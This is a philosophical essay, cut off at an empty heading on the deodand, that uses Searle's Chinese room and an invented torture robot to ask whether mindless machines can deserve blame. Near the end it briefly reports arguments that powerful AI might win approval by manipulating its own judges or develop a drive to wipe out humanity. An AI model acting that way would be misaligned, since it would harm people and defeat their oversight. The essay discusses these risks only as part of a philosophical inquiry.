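# Can a machine with no mental states be morally responsible for the harm it causes?

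## What it takes to be responsible for harm

In the torture-robot thought experiment, a robot inflicts severe pain on a person. The man who runs it follows a rulebook, taking in symbols and sending others back without knowing what any of them do. The case resembles John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese gives good Chinese answers in the same way. If Searle is right that following rules like this produces no understanding, the robot itself understands, wants and feels nothing. It is then unclear whether the robot can deserve blame or is only a cause of harm, as lightning is.

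"Responsible" has two senses here. Causal responsibility means being among the causes of an outcome, and lightning has it for plenty of barn fires. Moral responsibility means standing in such a relation to an act that one can deserve praise or blame for it. The two come apart in ordinary life. Suppose a woman flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. She caused the explosion, and her innocence does not change that, but it would be odd to blame her for it. A person is blameworthy when she is morally responsible for something wrong and has no adequate excuse. (People also say "moral responsibility" when they mean a duty, which is a different matter, since one can have a duty before having done anything at all.)

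### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an act if and only if she had enough control over it and was aware of what she was doing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Both conditions appear in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, where people are praised and blamed for voluntary acts, and compulsion or ignorance makes an act involuntary. His example of compulsion is a man carried off by the wind, because the cause is outside him and he contributes nothing. One of his examples of ignorance is a man who fires a catapult when he only meant to show how it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists a further condition, a causal connection between the person and the outcome, which a machine that causes harm plainly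 meets.

Whether someone is to blame for harm depends partly on what they knew. Suppose John presses a button on the wall of a gym. It starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems blameless. But if he had thrown away the manual his employer gave him, or walked past a sign above the button warning what it did, he may be to blame for his ignorance, and most philosophers think that ignorance of this kind does not excuse him. Aristotle reports that lawmakers doubled the penalties for drunken offenders because they could have avoided getting drunk.

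The awareness John needs seems to be less than knowledge in the strict sense. In an example by the philosopher Gideon Rosen, a man named Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic he bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. The arsenic happens to be real. Dorfman had no good grounds for believing that it was, so he did not know it, but he is as blameworthy as if he had. A true belief seems to be enough, and some philosophers would accept a false one. Philosophers also disagree about whether the belief must be conscious at the time. Many would blame a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food, even though she is not thinking about the allergy at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one camp that requires conscious belief at the moment of action and another that accepts dormant beliefs, but if Searle is right, the robot has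 neither kind.

Control is harder to define. On one view, a person controls an act only if she could have done otherwise, which would rule out a machine that can only do what its rules dictate. Harry Frankfurt challenged this view in 1969 with a story in which Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and stands ready to interfere with his thinking if he wavers. Jones goes ahead on his own, so Black never steps in. Jones had no alternative, yet he still seems responsible. Critics doubt that the story rules out every alternative, but it persuaded many philosophers to look at how an act comes about. In the most influential account to result, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that the process behind the act must be the agent's own and must respond to reasons. A man under hypnosis doesn't meet this standard because he would do the same thing whatever reasons there were against it. The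 process can miss some good reasons, but it must follow an intelligible pattern and take some moral reasons into account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

Whether the robot could pass depends on what counts as responding to a reason. If its rulebook has an entry for the sounds of someone begging it to stop, its behaviour will vary with those sounds. Roughly, Searle and his critics disagree about whether the robot would then be responding to a reason or only to a sound.

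### Resentment and the will behind an act

Control and knowledge determine when blame is appropriate, but not what blame is. The most discussed answer to that second question comes from Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he does it out of contempt, but I will feel much resentment only in the second case. I resent the attitude the act shows towards me, whether ill will or indifference to my getting hurt. Later philosophers speak of the quality of will in an act. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and the like "reactive attitudes", and held that they rest on a demand for a certain degree of goodwill from other people. Resentment felt on someone else's behalf is moral indignation, which is presumably what most people would feel on first hearing about the robot's victim.

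Two kinds of plea can remove resentment, which Gary Watson named excuses and exemptions. An excuse, such as "He didn't know" or "he was pushed", shows that the person never failed in the goodwill we may still demand from him. An exemption, such as "He's only a child", gives us a reason to stop demanding it. We take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards someone exempt, and see him as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". We can fear, pity or even fight him, but we cannot quarrel with him.

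Strawson was writing about human beings, so applying his account to machines takes an extra step. The robot does not seem to have an excuse, since an excuse shows that a person's will was not at fault, and the robot has no will. Exemption fits better, but it is still a stretch, because the people Strawson exempts have wills, however immature or disturbed. A defender of blaming the robot might answer that Strawson's list includes indifference, and that nothing could be more indifferent to a victim than this machine. But in that sense a falling rock is indifferent too. Some recent accounts can exclude the rock. Rosen holds that a person is blameworthy when the thoughts contained in resentment are true of him, including the thought that he showed an objectionable pattern of concern. Strabbing's account adds the thought that he could have acted with a better will. Neither thought is true of something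 that has no concerns.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known worry about Strawson's approach. If being responsible is a matter of how a community responds to people, then the community's responses would seem to be beyond criticism, and a society that came to resent its robots would thereby make them responsible. R. Jay Wallace accepts that the facts about responsibility depend on our practices, but he holds that those practices include a commitment to fairness, which people can use to correct them. On a view like his, widespread anger at a machine would not be enough to make it blameworthy.

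### Blame as a way of changing conduct

On forward-looking accounts, blaming people is justified by the good it does, chiefly in getting them to behave better. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is just asking where to apply a motive, that is, whom to punish or reward for it to work. He thought that civilised people should give up the idea of punishment as retribution for a past wrong. J. J. C. Smart held in 1961 that to call someone responsible is to suppose that he would have refrained if he had been given a motive to. These accounts are appealing because they don't require us to settle whether the will is free, and because they excuse a man carried off by the wind, since threats do not change where the wind takes him.

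These accounts seem more open to machine responsibility, since they might count a robot as responsible if penalising it made it stop torturing people. Whether they do depends on what "motive" means. In the literal sense, incentives can't motivate a robot that wants nothing, so these accounts exclude it too. If a motive is any adjustment that improves future behaviour, the robot qualifies, but so does every lift that an engineer can reset, and few people think that resetting a lift is a way of blaming it.

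The older objections to Smart's account have nothing to do with machines. Wallace complained that it leaves out the attitude in blame, which looks back to a particular person and what he did. Influencing anyone may have good effects, and in unusual cases those effects could even favour treating a known innocent as guilty. Strawson had similarly argued that a practice's success in regulating behaviour is not the right sort of basis for condemning people, as we understand condemnation. But he did not deny that blame has such effects, and by the end of his lecture he allows that the forward-looking view would be right if its holders changed it radically enough and remembered that blame expresses our attitudes as well as influencing conduct. McGeer (2014) goes further and reads Strawson as a consequentialist, so the two camps may be closer than they look. Manuel Vargas has since proposed a mixed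 view, on which the system of praise and blame as a whole is justified by helping people become better moral agents.

### Two meanings of "no mental states"

To say that a machine has no mental states can mean that it has no experiences, or that it has no beliefs, desires or intentions either. Philosophers use "phenomenal consciousness" for experience: a state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Sentience is narrower, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Seeing a square is an experience but need not be pleasant or unpleasant, whereas pain hurts. Intentional states are states that are about something, such as the belief that it is raining or the desire for an umbrella. ("Intentional" is a technical term here and does not mean "on purpose".)

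Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that intentional states, such as beliefs and intentions, do not require experience. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and brings her passport when she travels to Zurich, but there is nothing it is like for her to hold that belief. When Ambre raises her arm, the arm may feel heavy, but the intention to raise it has no feel of its own. These examples do not prove Semler's claim, since Kaitlyn and Ambre are conscious, and it could be that only conscious beings have beliefs and intentions, even unfelt ones. Her better evidence is that the leading theories of belief do not appeal to experience. They explain belief by inner representations, patterns of behaviour, or a state's causes and effects, and an unconscious thing could in principle have any of these. Desire is a less clear case, because some philosophers tie it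 to pleasure. Semler also lists direct opponents of her view. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn hold that intentionality requires experiencing psychological states, and Kenneth Einar Himma holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness.

"No mental states" is a stronger claim than "no experiences." Experiences are mental states, so a thing with no mental states has no experiences. But if Semler is right, a thing with no experiences might still believe that it is hurting someone and intend to go on. On Searle's view, the torture robot has no experiences, beliefs or intentions, which is why the knowledge condition and Strawson's account both count so strongly against holding it responsible. It would be much harder to dismiss the responsibility of a robot that had beliefs and intentions but felt nothing. If Himma and the others are right, no such robot could exist, and most of the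 stronger claim would follow from the weaker one.

### Agents and patients

An infant who pokes her father in the eye hurts him and does him no wrong. If he pokes her for his own amusement, he wrongs her. She is a moral patient, a being that others can wrong, and not yet a moral agent, which on Semler's definition is one that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "patient" more broadly, for whoever or whatever an action affects. A scratched car would count in that sense, though the only one wronged is its owner.)

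Moral agency requires more than the ability to act. Toddlers do things on purpose, but Semler argues that they are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness. Aristotle similarly held that children act voluntarily but do not choose, since he took choice to be desire that follows deliberation. Moral agency also develops gradually. Strawson observed that parents move by degrees from managing a child to making real demands of it. People can wrong an infant even though it cannot do wrong itself, so whether a robot can do wrong is a separate question from whether anyone can wrong it.

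Lightning and erosion have no mind at all. A hospital program and the fictional computer HAL 9000 have at most beliefs and aims of a disputed kind. Carissa Véliz's "moral zombies" act just as moral agents do but experience nothing, while psychopaths have experiences but lack guilt and empathy. Companies have no feelings beyond those of their members. With robot interrogators and autonomous weapons, the human minds are so far removed from the harm that there may be a responsibility gap, where blame seems called for although nobody meets the conditions for it.

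## The torture robot run by Searle's rule-follower

### The Chinese room

Searle devised his room in response to programs that answered questions about stories. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written one that could handle stories about restaurants. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. Most people will say no when asked whether he ate it, although the story never mentions it. Schank's machines could give the same sort of answer because they had general information about restaurants. Some researchers held that a machine like this literally understands the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called their view "strong AI", the view that the right program is enough to give a computer understanding and other mental states.

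To test this, Searle imagines doing the computer's work himself. He sits in a locked room, and people outside hand him batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He doesn't know that they call one batch a script, another a story and another questions. They also give him rules in English for matching the symbols with one another and for sending certain symbols back. The rules pick out each symbol by its shape, so he can follow them without knowing what anything means. With practice, he sends back answers as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories, and to someone outside, the two sets of answers look equally good. But he understands the English stories and nothing of the Chinese ones. In Chinese he has everything that a computer gets from running the program, so Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand the stories either.

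The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes the reasoning. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese, so strong AI is false.

Searle accepts that machines can think. He says that our brains are machines and that they think, and he allows that Martians might think with brains of some other material. But he denies that a program could ever be enough by itself for thinking. He holds that a thinking thing needs the causal powers of a brain, and that stones, wind and water pipes lack them whatever program they run.

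### A room inside a robot

Some people at Yale told Searle that Schank's computer failed to understand because it had no contact with the world. They said it would understand if it were inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle answered this "robot reply" by imagining the room inside the robot. Some of the symbols that reach the man now come from the camera, and some that he sends out drive the motors in the robot's arms and legs. He doesn't know this, and he is still only matching shapes. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and program.

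The robot in this exchange walks, eats, drinks and hammers nails. In the torture-robot case, it instead hammers a person it is holding down in front of its camera. The camera's picture and the person's sounds reach the room as Chinese characters. The man looks them up and sends out other characters, which raise and lower the robot's arm. The blows may come faster when the victim begs, but the man experiences only dull clerical work. Answering a further objection, Searle says that the man in his original robot case "doesn't intend to move the robot's arm", and he calls the robot "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

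The torture case is adapted from Searle's passage, in which the robot harms nobody. The closest published case seems to be a version of Searle's room about moral language. In *Hannibal in the Morality Room*, Moon (2022) argues that a computer could talk about morality just as a human does and still not literally make moral judgements, if all it did was run the right algorithm. Semler also remarks on a moral version of the room. Moon asks whether a machine can judge that cruelty is wrong, but the torture robot only has to hurt someone and need not say anything about morality.

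A robot would need only a page of rules to hurt someone by hitting whatever is in front of it. A robot that interrogated its victim, caught him lying and taunted him would need rules good enough to hold a conversation. Searle's argument, if it is sound, applies to both robots, because he says it doesn't depend on the details of the program. But his critics would expect only the robot that can talk to have a mind, if either does.

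### Changing the man, the rules and their author

In the basic version of the case, the man has plenty of control. He could stop the arm at any time by putting down his pencil, and he responds to reasons as well as any clerk does. But he doesn't believe he is hurting anyone, so he is like the woman whose light switch sets off an explosion. He would lose that excuse if his ignorance were his own fault. If he hears a scream through the wall whenever he sends out a certain character, and decides not to think about it, he is more like John walking past the warning sign in the gym. On Searle's view, the robot meets neither condition, because it has no beliefs and no reasons to respond to.

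The remaining candidates for blame are the people who wrote the rules. In Searle's 1990 retelling of the story in Scientific American, the rulebook is the program, the people who wrote it are the programmers, and Searle is the computer. The writers controlled what went into the rulebook, but the story doesn't specify what they knew. If they wrote careful rules for hammering nails and could not have foreseen that the robot would mistake a person for a plank, then nobody is to blame for that person's terrible suffering.

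If someone tells the man what the robot is doing and he carries on, he meets both conditions and is blameworthy, unless someone is forcing him to continue. He still understands no Chinese. He can't tell which character brings the arm down and which one lifts it, so he couldn't make the torture gentler if he wanted to. He knows only that his work is hurting someone and that the hurting will stop if he stops, but that is enough to make him blameworthy. The understanding he needs to be blameworthy is therefore different from the understanding that Searle's argument is about. The program hasn't changed either, so if the robot was mindless before, it still is, and any indifference to the victim is the man's.

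He might also find out gradually. In *Understanding the Chinese Room*, a critical essay on his own website, Rosenfelder imagines a rule that tells the man to write "horse" whenever he sees a certain character. He asks whether anyone could still maintain that the man understood no Chinese if there were enough rules like that. A rulebook with English entries for "arm", "hammer" and "scream" would give the man a fair idea of his job, and his excuse would weaken with each entry he read.

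Searle also imagines a man who has memorised all the rules and works outdoors, doing everything in his head. In the torture case he would need a radio link to the robot, because if he did the hitting himself, he would see and feel what his hands were doing and would no longer be ignorant. But as long as the robot is out of sight, memorising the rules leaves him as innocent as before, since he can recite every rule without knowing that any of them concerns a person in pain. Rosenfelder objects that nobody could memorise so much. He estimates that a program as complicated as a brain, with one rule for each of ten billion neurons, would fill 200,000 thick volumes and six miles of shelves, and he has since added that 86 billion neurons is a better figure. The objection matters less for a crude torture robot, whose rules anyone could learn in an afternoon, but such a robot gives us little reason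 to suspect a mind.

If clockwork replaces the man and carries out the same rules, the victim feels no difference. Searle mentions stranger substitutes, including water pipes, wind machines and a computer made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, which Joseph Weizenbaum showed how to build. Searle says that when there is a man in the robot, he is the only real locus of intentionality, so a robot full of clockwork has none. Nobody at the scene meets either the control condition or the knowledge condition, and the only people who might are those who designed the clockwork or set it going. The swap also shows how little the man's mind contributed to the torture in the basic version, since he was thinking only about shapes.

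Leibniz made a similar point by imagining a thinking machine so large that one could walk into it as into a mill. He said a visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. A visitor inside the torture robot would find no cruelty either. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone walking around inside an enormous brain would see at best squirts of neurotransmitters. Human torturers have brains like that, so failing to find malice among the robot's parts is weak evidence that the robot as a whole has none.

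The case is different if the person who wrote the rules wanted the victim to suffer. She knew what the rules would do and chose to write them, so she meets both conditions. She also shows ill will, whether a man or clockwork carries the rules out. She may be asleep or dead when the arm moves, but that excuses her no more than it would excuse someone who posts a bomb. The man, if he knows nothing, is as innocent as the postman. This fits Searle's general view that people extend their own purposes into their tools, and that any intentionality a computer seems to have is really in the minds of its programmers and users. If Searle is right, the robot's apparent cruelty belongs to the person who wrote its rules, just as the malice in a poison-pen letter belongs to the writer and not the paper.

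### An argument against blaming the robot

If Searle is right, the robot is blameless in every version of the case. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A thing is blameworthy for a harm only if it showed ill will or indifference towards the victim, or was to blame for not knowing what it was doing.
2. Ill will, indifference and blameworthy ignorance all require mental states.
3. The torture robot has no mental states.
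4. So the torture robot is not blameworthy.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The claim about what blame requires draws on Aristotle and Strawson, and people who see blame purely as a way of changing conduct may reject it. Others accept something like it but give machines a lesser status. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, quotes a proposal by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that an agent is morally accountable for something if the thing can be morally assessed and the agent is its source. To be morally responsible as well, the agent must show "the right intentional states". The torture robot, if it counts as an agent at all, could then be accountable without being responsible, which is consistent with the argument. Himma's definition of a moral agent, which the survey also quotes, is more demanding, requiring the capacity to choose freely,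 deliberate about what one ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in standard cases.

*The Compatibilist in the Chinese Room* (2017), a personal essay, also starts from Strawson and Searle but reaches the opposite conclusion, that we may hold programs responsible despite their deterministic behaviour. But the robot here is excused because it has no will, good or bad, not because it is deterministic. It would still have no will if the man rolled dice to decide between rules.

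Ill will requires mental states because it is an attitude towards a person. We resent indifference in someone who knows that we are in pain, or could easily have noticed, and gives it no weight. A falling rock is not indifferent in that sense. The forgetful babysitter's fault is something missing from her mind, but if she is to blame, it is because she had learned about the allergy and could have remembered it. The robot has never learned anything in that sense. So indifference and blameworthy ignorance may not be mental states themselves, but only something with a mind can be guilty of them. This argument does not require the mind to be conscious.

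People are most likely to dispute the claim that the robot has no mental states. The person telling the story can stipulate that claim, which makes it true in the story whatever we discover about real robots. The argument shows that something without mental states would not be blameworthy, however much it looked like a torturer. But it tells us nothing about a real machine until someone shows that the machine also lacks mental states. The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment* (2023), discussing ChatGPT, argues that if genuine ethical action requires intentions or beliefs, and if a language model lacks them, then the model cannot be genuinely ethical. Someone still has to show that the model lacks them.

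Functionalists would object even to the stipulation, because they hold that a state counts as mental because of what it does, such as the behaviour it leads to. On their view, if a robot had a state that did everything malice does, that state would be malice, and stipulating otherwise would be like stipulating a four-sided triangle. This objection would not apply to a robot that only hits things.

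Even if Searle's Chinese room argument works, it doesn't show that the robot has no mind. It proves only that running a program is not enough for understanding. Something that runs a program can still have a mind, as the man in the room does, and something that doesn't understand language might still want to hurt someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support Searle's later conclusions about consciousness and intentionality. Someone who separates these from understanding could hold that a sophisticated robot has the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog without understanding any language. Such a robot could be vicious, though presumably no more blameworthy than a vicious dog.

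To conclude from the Chinese room that the robot has no mind, Searle needs his further claim that only things with the causal powers of a brain can have intentional states. He also needs to assume that a system of wires, paper and a clerk lacks those powers, and he treats the question of what else could have them as empirical. He says that the robot has no intentional states, but he also makes the weaker claim that once we know a man with a rulebook accounts for everything the robot does, the hypothesis that it has a mind is "unwarranted and unnecessary". Having no reason to believe the robot has a mind is different from having a reason to believe it doesn't. The weaker claim may be enough for practical purposes, since we shouldn't blame anything without evidence that it did wrong.

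### If the whole system understands

The best-known reply to Searle, which he calls the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the system as a whole does. That system includes the man, the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Margaret Boden, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave a related reason for accepting this reply. She argued that people, not their brains, understand English, and that expecting the man in the robot to understand is like expecting a brain to understand.

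If this is right, the man's innocence does not show that the robot is innocent. None of a human torturer's neurons knows what he is doing, and nobody thinks this excuses him. The philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious, and suggested that they would find it implausible that together they made up someone who understood English. They would be wrong, and the man running the torture robot could likewise be wrong if he doubted that it understood what it was doing.

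A system that understood the victim's pleas would have the knowledge the man lacks, and it might also be cruel. At MIT in 1974, Lawrence Davis described a giant robot run by offices full of people connected by telephone. The system met every condition that some functionalist theory set for being in pain. Daniel Dennett, who reported the example, wrote that if the theory is true, the robot is in real pain, even though the people in the offices are only doing their jobs. If pain can arise this way, presumably cruelty can too, and people who wish nobody any harm could together make up a machine that enjoys hurting people.

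Understanding alone would not make the system cruel. Doctors understand pain very well without being cruel. A system could understand every word its victim said and want nothing, or want only to record accurately how loudly people scream. To be blameworthy, it would need something like a wish to hurt the victim, or at least a failure to care that it was hurting him. It would probably also need some ability to respond to moral reasons. We could not find out whether it has any of this by questioning the man. We would have to examine the program, as Rosenfelder says about finding out what a program knows. If we found that the system could suffer as well as want things, it would also be a moral patient, and we could wrong it by burning its rulebook.

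Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the rules. The whole system is then inside the man, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system can't understand it either. Applied to the torture robot, the argument would be that there is no cruelty in the system because there is none in the man. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as a man's heart may weigh 300 grams when he doesn't. Cole and Ned Block argue that memorising the rules would produce something like two people in one head. In the torture case, one would be an innocent rule-follower and the other might be a torturer, and imprisoning the torturer would mean imprisoning the rule-follower too.

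Cole argues that there is a second person because the answers coming out of the room aren't Searle's. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply doesn't depend on Searle's height, breakfast, beliefs or memories. Likewise, if the victim asked the robot why it was doing this and it gave a reason, the reason would not be the clerk's. Searle could answer that the reason was the author's, or nobody's, as when a character in a novel explains himself.

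Searle's better objection to the systems reply is that its supporters give no independent reason to think that the system understands. As far as he can tell, their only ground is that it gives the right answers, but whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that his stomach also processes information, under some description, and nobody credits it with understanding. The objection seems fair, but the systems reply still undermines the step from the man's ignorance to the robot's, even though it provides no evidence that any robot is cruel. If all the robot does is hit people, there is no reason to think it has a mind, but if it talks as well as a person does, Searle's thought experiment doesn't settle whether it has a mind, and so whether it could be blameworthy.

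### From "this is evil" to "this has a mind"

Someone who saw the robot at work might reason in the other direction: this is evil, only something with a mind can be evil, and so this thing has a mind. The trouble is that "evil" can mean two things. People call earthquakes and plagues natural evils because of the suffering they cause. The torture is certainly evil in that sense, but so are many things that have no mind. "Evil" can also mean malicious, and malice does require a mind. But then the observer can't know that the robot is evil until she knows that it has a mind, so she has assumed what she set out to prove. (Whether the law would count its act as torture is a separate question.)

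She can learn little about the cause from how horrifying the scene is, since the victim's pain is the same whether a man or clockwork is inside. The pattern of the robot's behaviour is better evidence. If it waits until the victim has begun to hope before it starts again, and changes its methods as he gets used to them, a mind would explain this very well. Searle partly agrees. If a robot behaved just like a human being, he says, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute intentional states to it until we knew more about it. We attribute them to dogs and apes because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because they are made of the same sort of stuff as we are. But if we opened the robot and found a man with a rulebook, we would have another explanation of its behaviour, and Searle thinks we would stop believing that it had a mind.

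The observer may still have been right that there was a mind behind the torture. The cunning she noticed could be that of the person who wrote the rules, and then her only mistake was to attribute it to the robot. She might also keep treating the robot as if it wanted to hurt people, because that is a good way to predict its next move. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, and she can do it without thinking that the robot deserves anything. Searle insists that whether a thing has a mind can't depend only on how an observer chooses to see it. Otherwise anyone could decide that people had no minds and that hurricanes did. Calling the robot wicked doesn't give it intentions, any more than it would a hurricane.

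### Whether a malicious machine must be conscious

Searle returned to harmful machines in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a 2014 review of books by Floridi and Nick Bostrom. Bostrom, a philosopher, had warned that superintelligent computers might destroy humanity. Searle did not think they would rise up and kill us by themselves, because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He accepted that a computer could fly aeroplanes or win at chess without being conscious. But he argued that if we are worried about a machine with malicious motives, the malice has to be real, and "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real".

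This claim is stronger than necessary to argue against blaming the robot, since that argument didn't involve consciousness. It is also more open to challenge, because on Semler's view an intention to hurt someone can be real without being felt. Searle's defenders might answer that malice also involves wanting the victim to suffer, and that perhaps nothing can want something in that way unless it can be pleased or disappointed.

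Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, whether or not the machine is conscious. Self-driving cars are dangerous enough for Google to have put great effort into making them safe, though nobody suspects the cars of malice. More powerful machines could also do harm without malice, Hibbard wrote. They might delude themselves about what they observe, or get approval for their actions by modifying the people who are supposed to judge them. People might also be too caught up in competing with one another to use such machines carefully. Floridi, in a letter to The New York Review of Books about the same review, agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think, but said that the pressing problem was what our environments are enabling them to achieve.

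In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström makes a similar case while granting, for the sake of argument, that Searle is right about the room. He says that if computers can't have real desires, they can still have "z-desires" (the z is for "zombie"), meaning whatever structures in the machine play the role that desires play in us. For example, a chess program that plays many fast games against itself and adjusts its own settings may come to favour putting both rooks on the same file, although none of its programmers told it to. Calling this preference a z-desire doesn't change the moves the program makes. Häggström thinks a machine could develop a z-desire to wipe out humanity in much the same way, and that its lack of real desires would be little comfort to its victims.

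The chess program also complicates the version of the torture case in which the author meant harm. If her rules can rewrite themselves, the robot may do something crueller than she had in mind, or do it to someone she never wanted to hurt. She could still be to blame for setting the robot going, but she would be guilty of recklessness, at least for the harm she didn't intend.

Hibbard and Häggström seem plainly right about the danger. The torture robot's victim needs protection from it whether or not anything inside it hates him. Searle may have meant only that computers could not intend to kill us, which is consistent with their killing us, but then he should not have offered it as a reason not to worry. His remark about malice is more persuasive as a claim about blame, and neither reply gives a reason to reject that claim. Häggström calls the z "utterly inconsequential", which is true when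 we are predicting where the rooks will go. But resentment is a response to someone's actual attitude towards us, and successful prediction cannot show whether z-malice is an attitude of that kind.

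## Lightning, erosion and the trial of objects

Philosophers traditionally distinguish natural evils, such as lightning and landslides, from moral evils, such as war and torture, which people commit. If the torture robot has no mind, it doesn't fit well in either group. It has no will, so it seems to belong with the natural evils, but what it does to its victim looks like a textbook moral evil.

### Artificial evil

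Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, proposed a third group for cases like this. They were thinking mainly of software, though they also mention robots. In one of their examples, a hospital monitor restarts during an operation because its software clashes with another program, putting the patient at greater risk. Nobody wanted that to happen, but it is not a natural disaster either. They say that if we call it bad luck or a technical incident, we are only admitting ignorance.

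They sort the causes of harm in two ways. A cause is artificial if it depends on people for its existence, and natural if it doesn't. It is autonomous if it has some control over what it does, senses its surroundings and responds to them in pursuit of its own goals, without anyone else stepping in. This gives four kinds, with examples from their paper:

| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | a person, an animal | a software virus, a robot |
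| Not autonomous | a flood, an earthquake | traffic, pollution |

Moral evil comes from the top left, when the person who does the harm is responsible for it. Natural evil comes from the bottom left, and also from people who are not responsible, such as a healthy woman who spreads a disease without knowing she carries it. Artificial evil is any evil from the right-hand column.

Lightning would go with the flood, so it is in the opposite corner from the torture robot. But Floridi and Sanders do not conclude that a robot can be to blame. They compare artificial agents to pets, which can do all sorts of harm but lack the intentionality, intelligence and freedom that responsibility requires. They would still call the robot evil in a derivative sense if it regularly did evil things, because on their account an action is evil if it does severe and unnecessary damage, whatever lies behind it. (They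 later argued that a mindless program can be a moral agent, which is a bolder claim.)

Floridi and Sanders partly accept the objection that artificial evil is only moral evil at one remove, and that the people who made the machine are to blame. They think this is true of things like pollution, which depend directly on what people do. But they think autonomous machines are more like children, whose parents may share the blame for what the children do but don't normally bear all of it. They also point out that someone who gives away a coin is hardly responsible for the decisions other people make by tossing it. In their view, the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, were only indirectly responsible for its win, because it had learned from a great many games.

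Neither comparison is very convincing. Parents lose responsibility for a child's actions largely because the child grows into someone who can answer for them, and the torture robot never does. A man who tosses a coin to decide whether to push somebody off a cliff is still to blame if he pushes them. A machine's independence may make its behaviour hard to predict, but its maker can still be to blame if she had good reason to expect this kind of harm. Floridi and Sanders say that some evil is "utterly gratuitous", meaning that nobody is to blame for it. That is surely true of some accidents with machines, but a machine's autonomy isn't enough to show that nobody is to blame.

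### Putting iron on trial

Some societies have put things on trial that nobody now thinks have minds. If these societies were blaming those things, then either blame doesn't require a mind or the societies were mistaken.

The Greek travel writer Pausanias, writing in the second century AD, lists the law courts of Athens in *Description of Greece* (translated 1918). One was at the Prytaneum, a public building, "where they try iron and all similar inanimate things". He believed that the court dated from the reign of the legendary king Erechtheus, when a man killed an ox at the altar of Zeus, left his axe there and fled into exile. He says the Athenians tried the axe, acquitted it and had repeated the trial every year since.

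The axe's trial sounds more like a ceremony because the Athenians repeated it every year, although the acquittal might suggest that they took the question of its guilt seriously. Pausanias doesn't say what the charge was or what a conviction would have achieved, and historians know very little about this court. He comes closer to crediting objects with a will when he adds that they have sometimes punished people justly "of their own accord". His best example is the scimitar of Cambyses, a Persian king. In Herodotus's version, it pierced his thigh in the same place where he had once stabbed a sacred bull. If Pausanias is treating the scimitar as responsible for anything, it is for a punishment he approves of.

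Plato is clearer about the purpose of such trials. His *Laws* sets out a legal code for an imaginary city, so it is evidence of what he thought sensible, not of what any court did. Under this code, if a lifeless thing kills someone, a relative must appoint the nearest neighbour to judge it, "thus making atonement on behalf of himself and all his kindred" (1926 translation, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*). If the thing is convicted, the family throws it out of the country. If an animal such as a mule kills someone, the relatives prosecute it for murder, and if the officials they have chosen convict it, they kill it and throw its body over the border.

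Judging the object seems to be meant to purify the family. Greeks commonly thought that a killing left a stain, whether or not anyone had meant harm, and that the stain could spread to a whole household. Elsewhere in the same book, a man who accidentally kills a friend in an athletic contest must be purified, after which he counts as pure, though nobody supposes he did wrong. Plato's rule for objects also covers a man who dies by falling against something, not just one it falls on. It would be strange to resent a rock that a man tripped and hit his head on, since the rock did not even move.

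The language is harder to explain away. Plato's translators use words like "convicted", and another version of the *Laws* has the family cast out "the guilty thing". But in that version the judgment also acquits the relatives of guilt, although they needn't have done anything either. Unlike blame, this guilt passes from a stone to a family and goes away when the family gets rid of the stone.

Plato exempts lightning and other bolts from heaven without explaining why. Mindlessness can't be the reason, since a falling roof tile is just as mindless and his law puts the tile on trial. The reason may be practical, since a lightning strike leaves nothing to throw over the border. Or it may be that the gods were supposed to have sent the lightning, and a neighbour has no right to judge the gods. On the second reading, Plato exempts lightning because there is a mind behind it, whereas people today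 who give lightning as an example of something blameless usually mean that there is no mind behind it.

### The deodand

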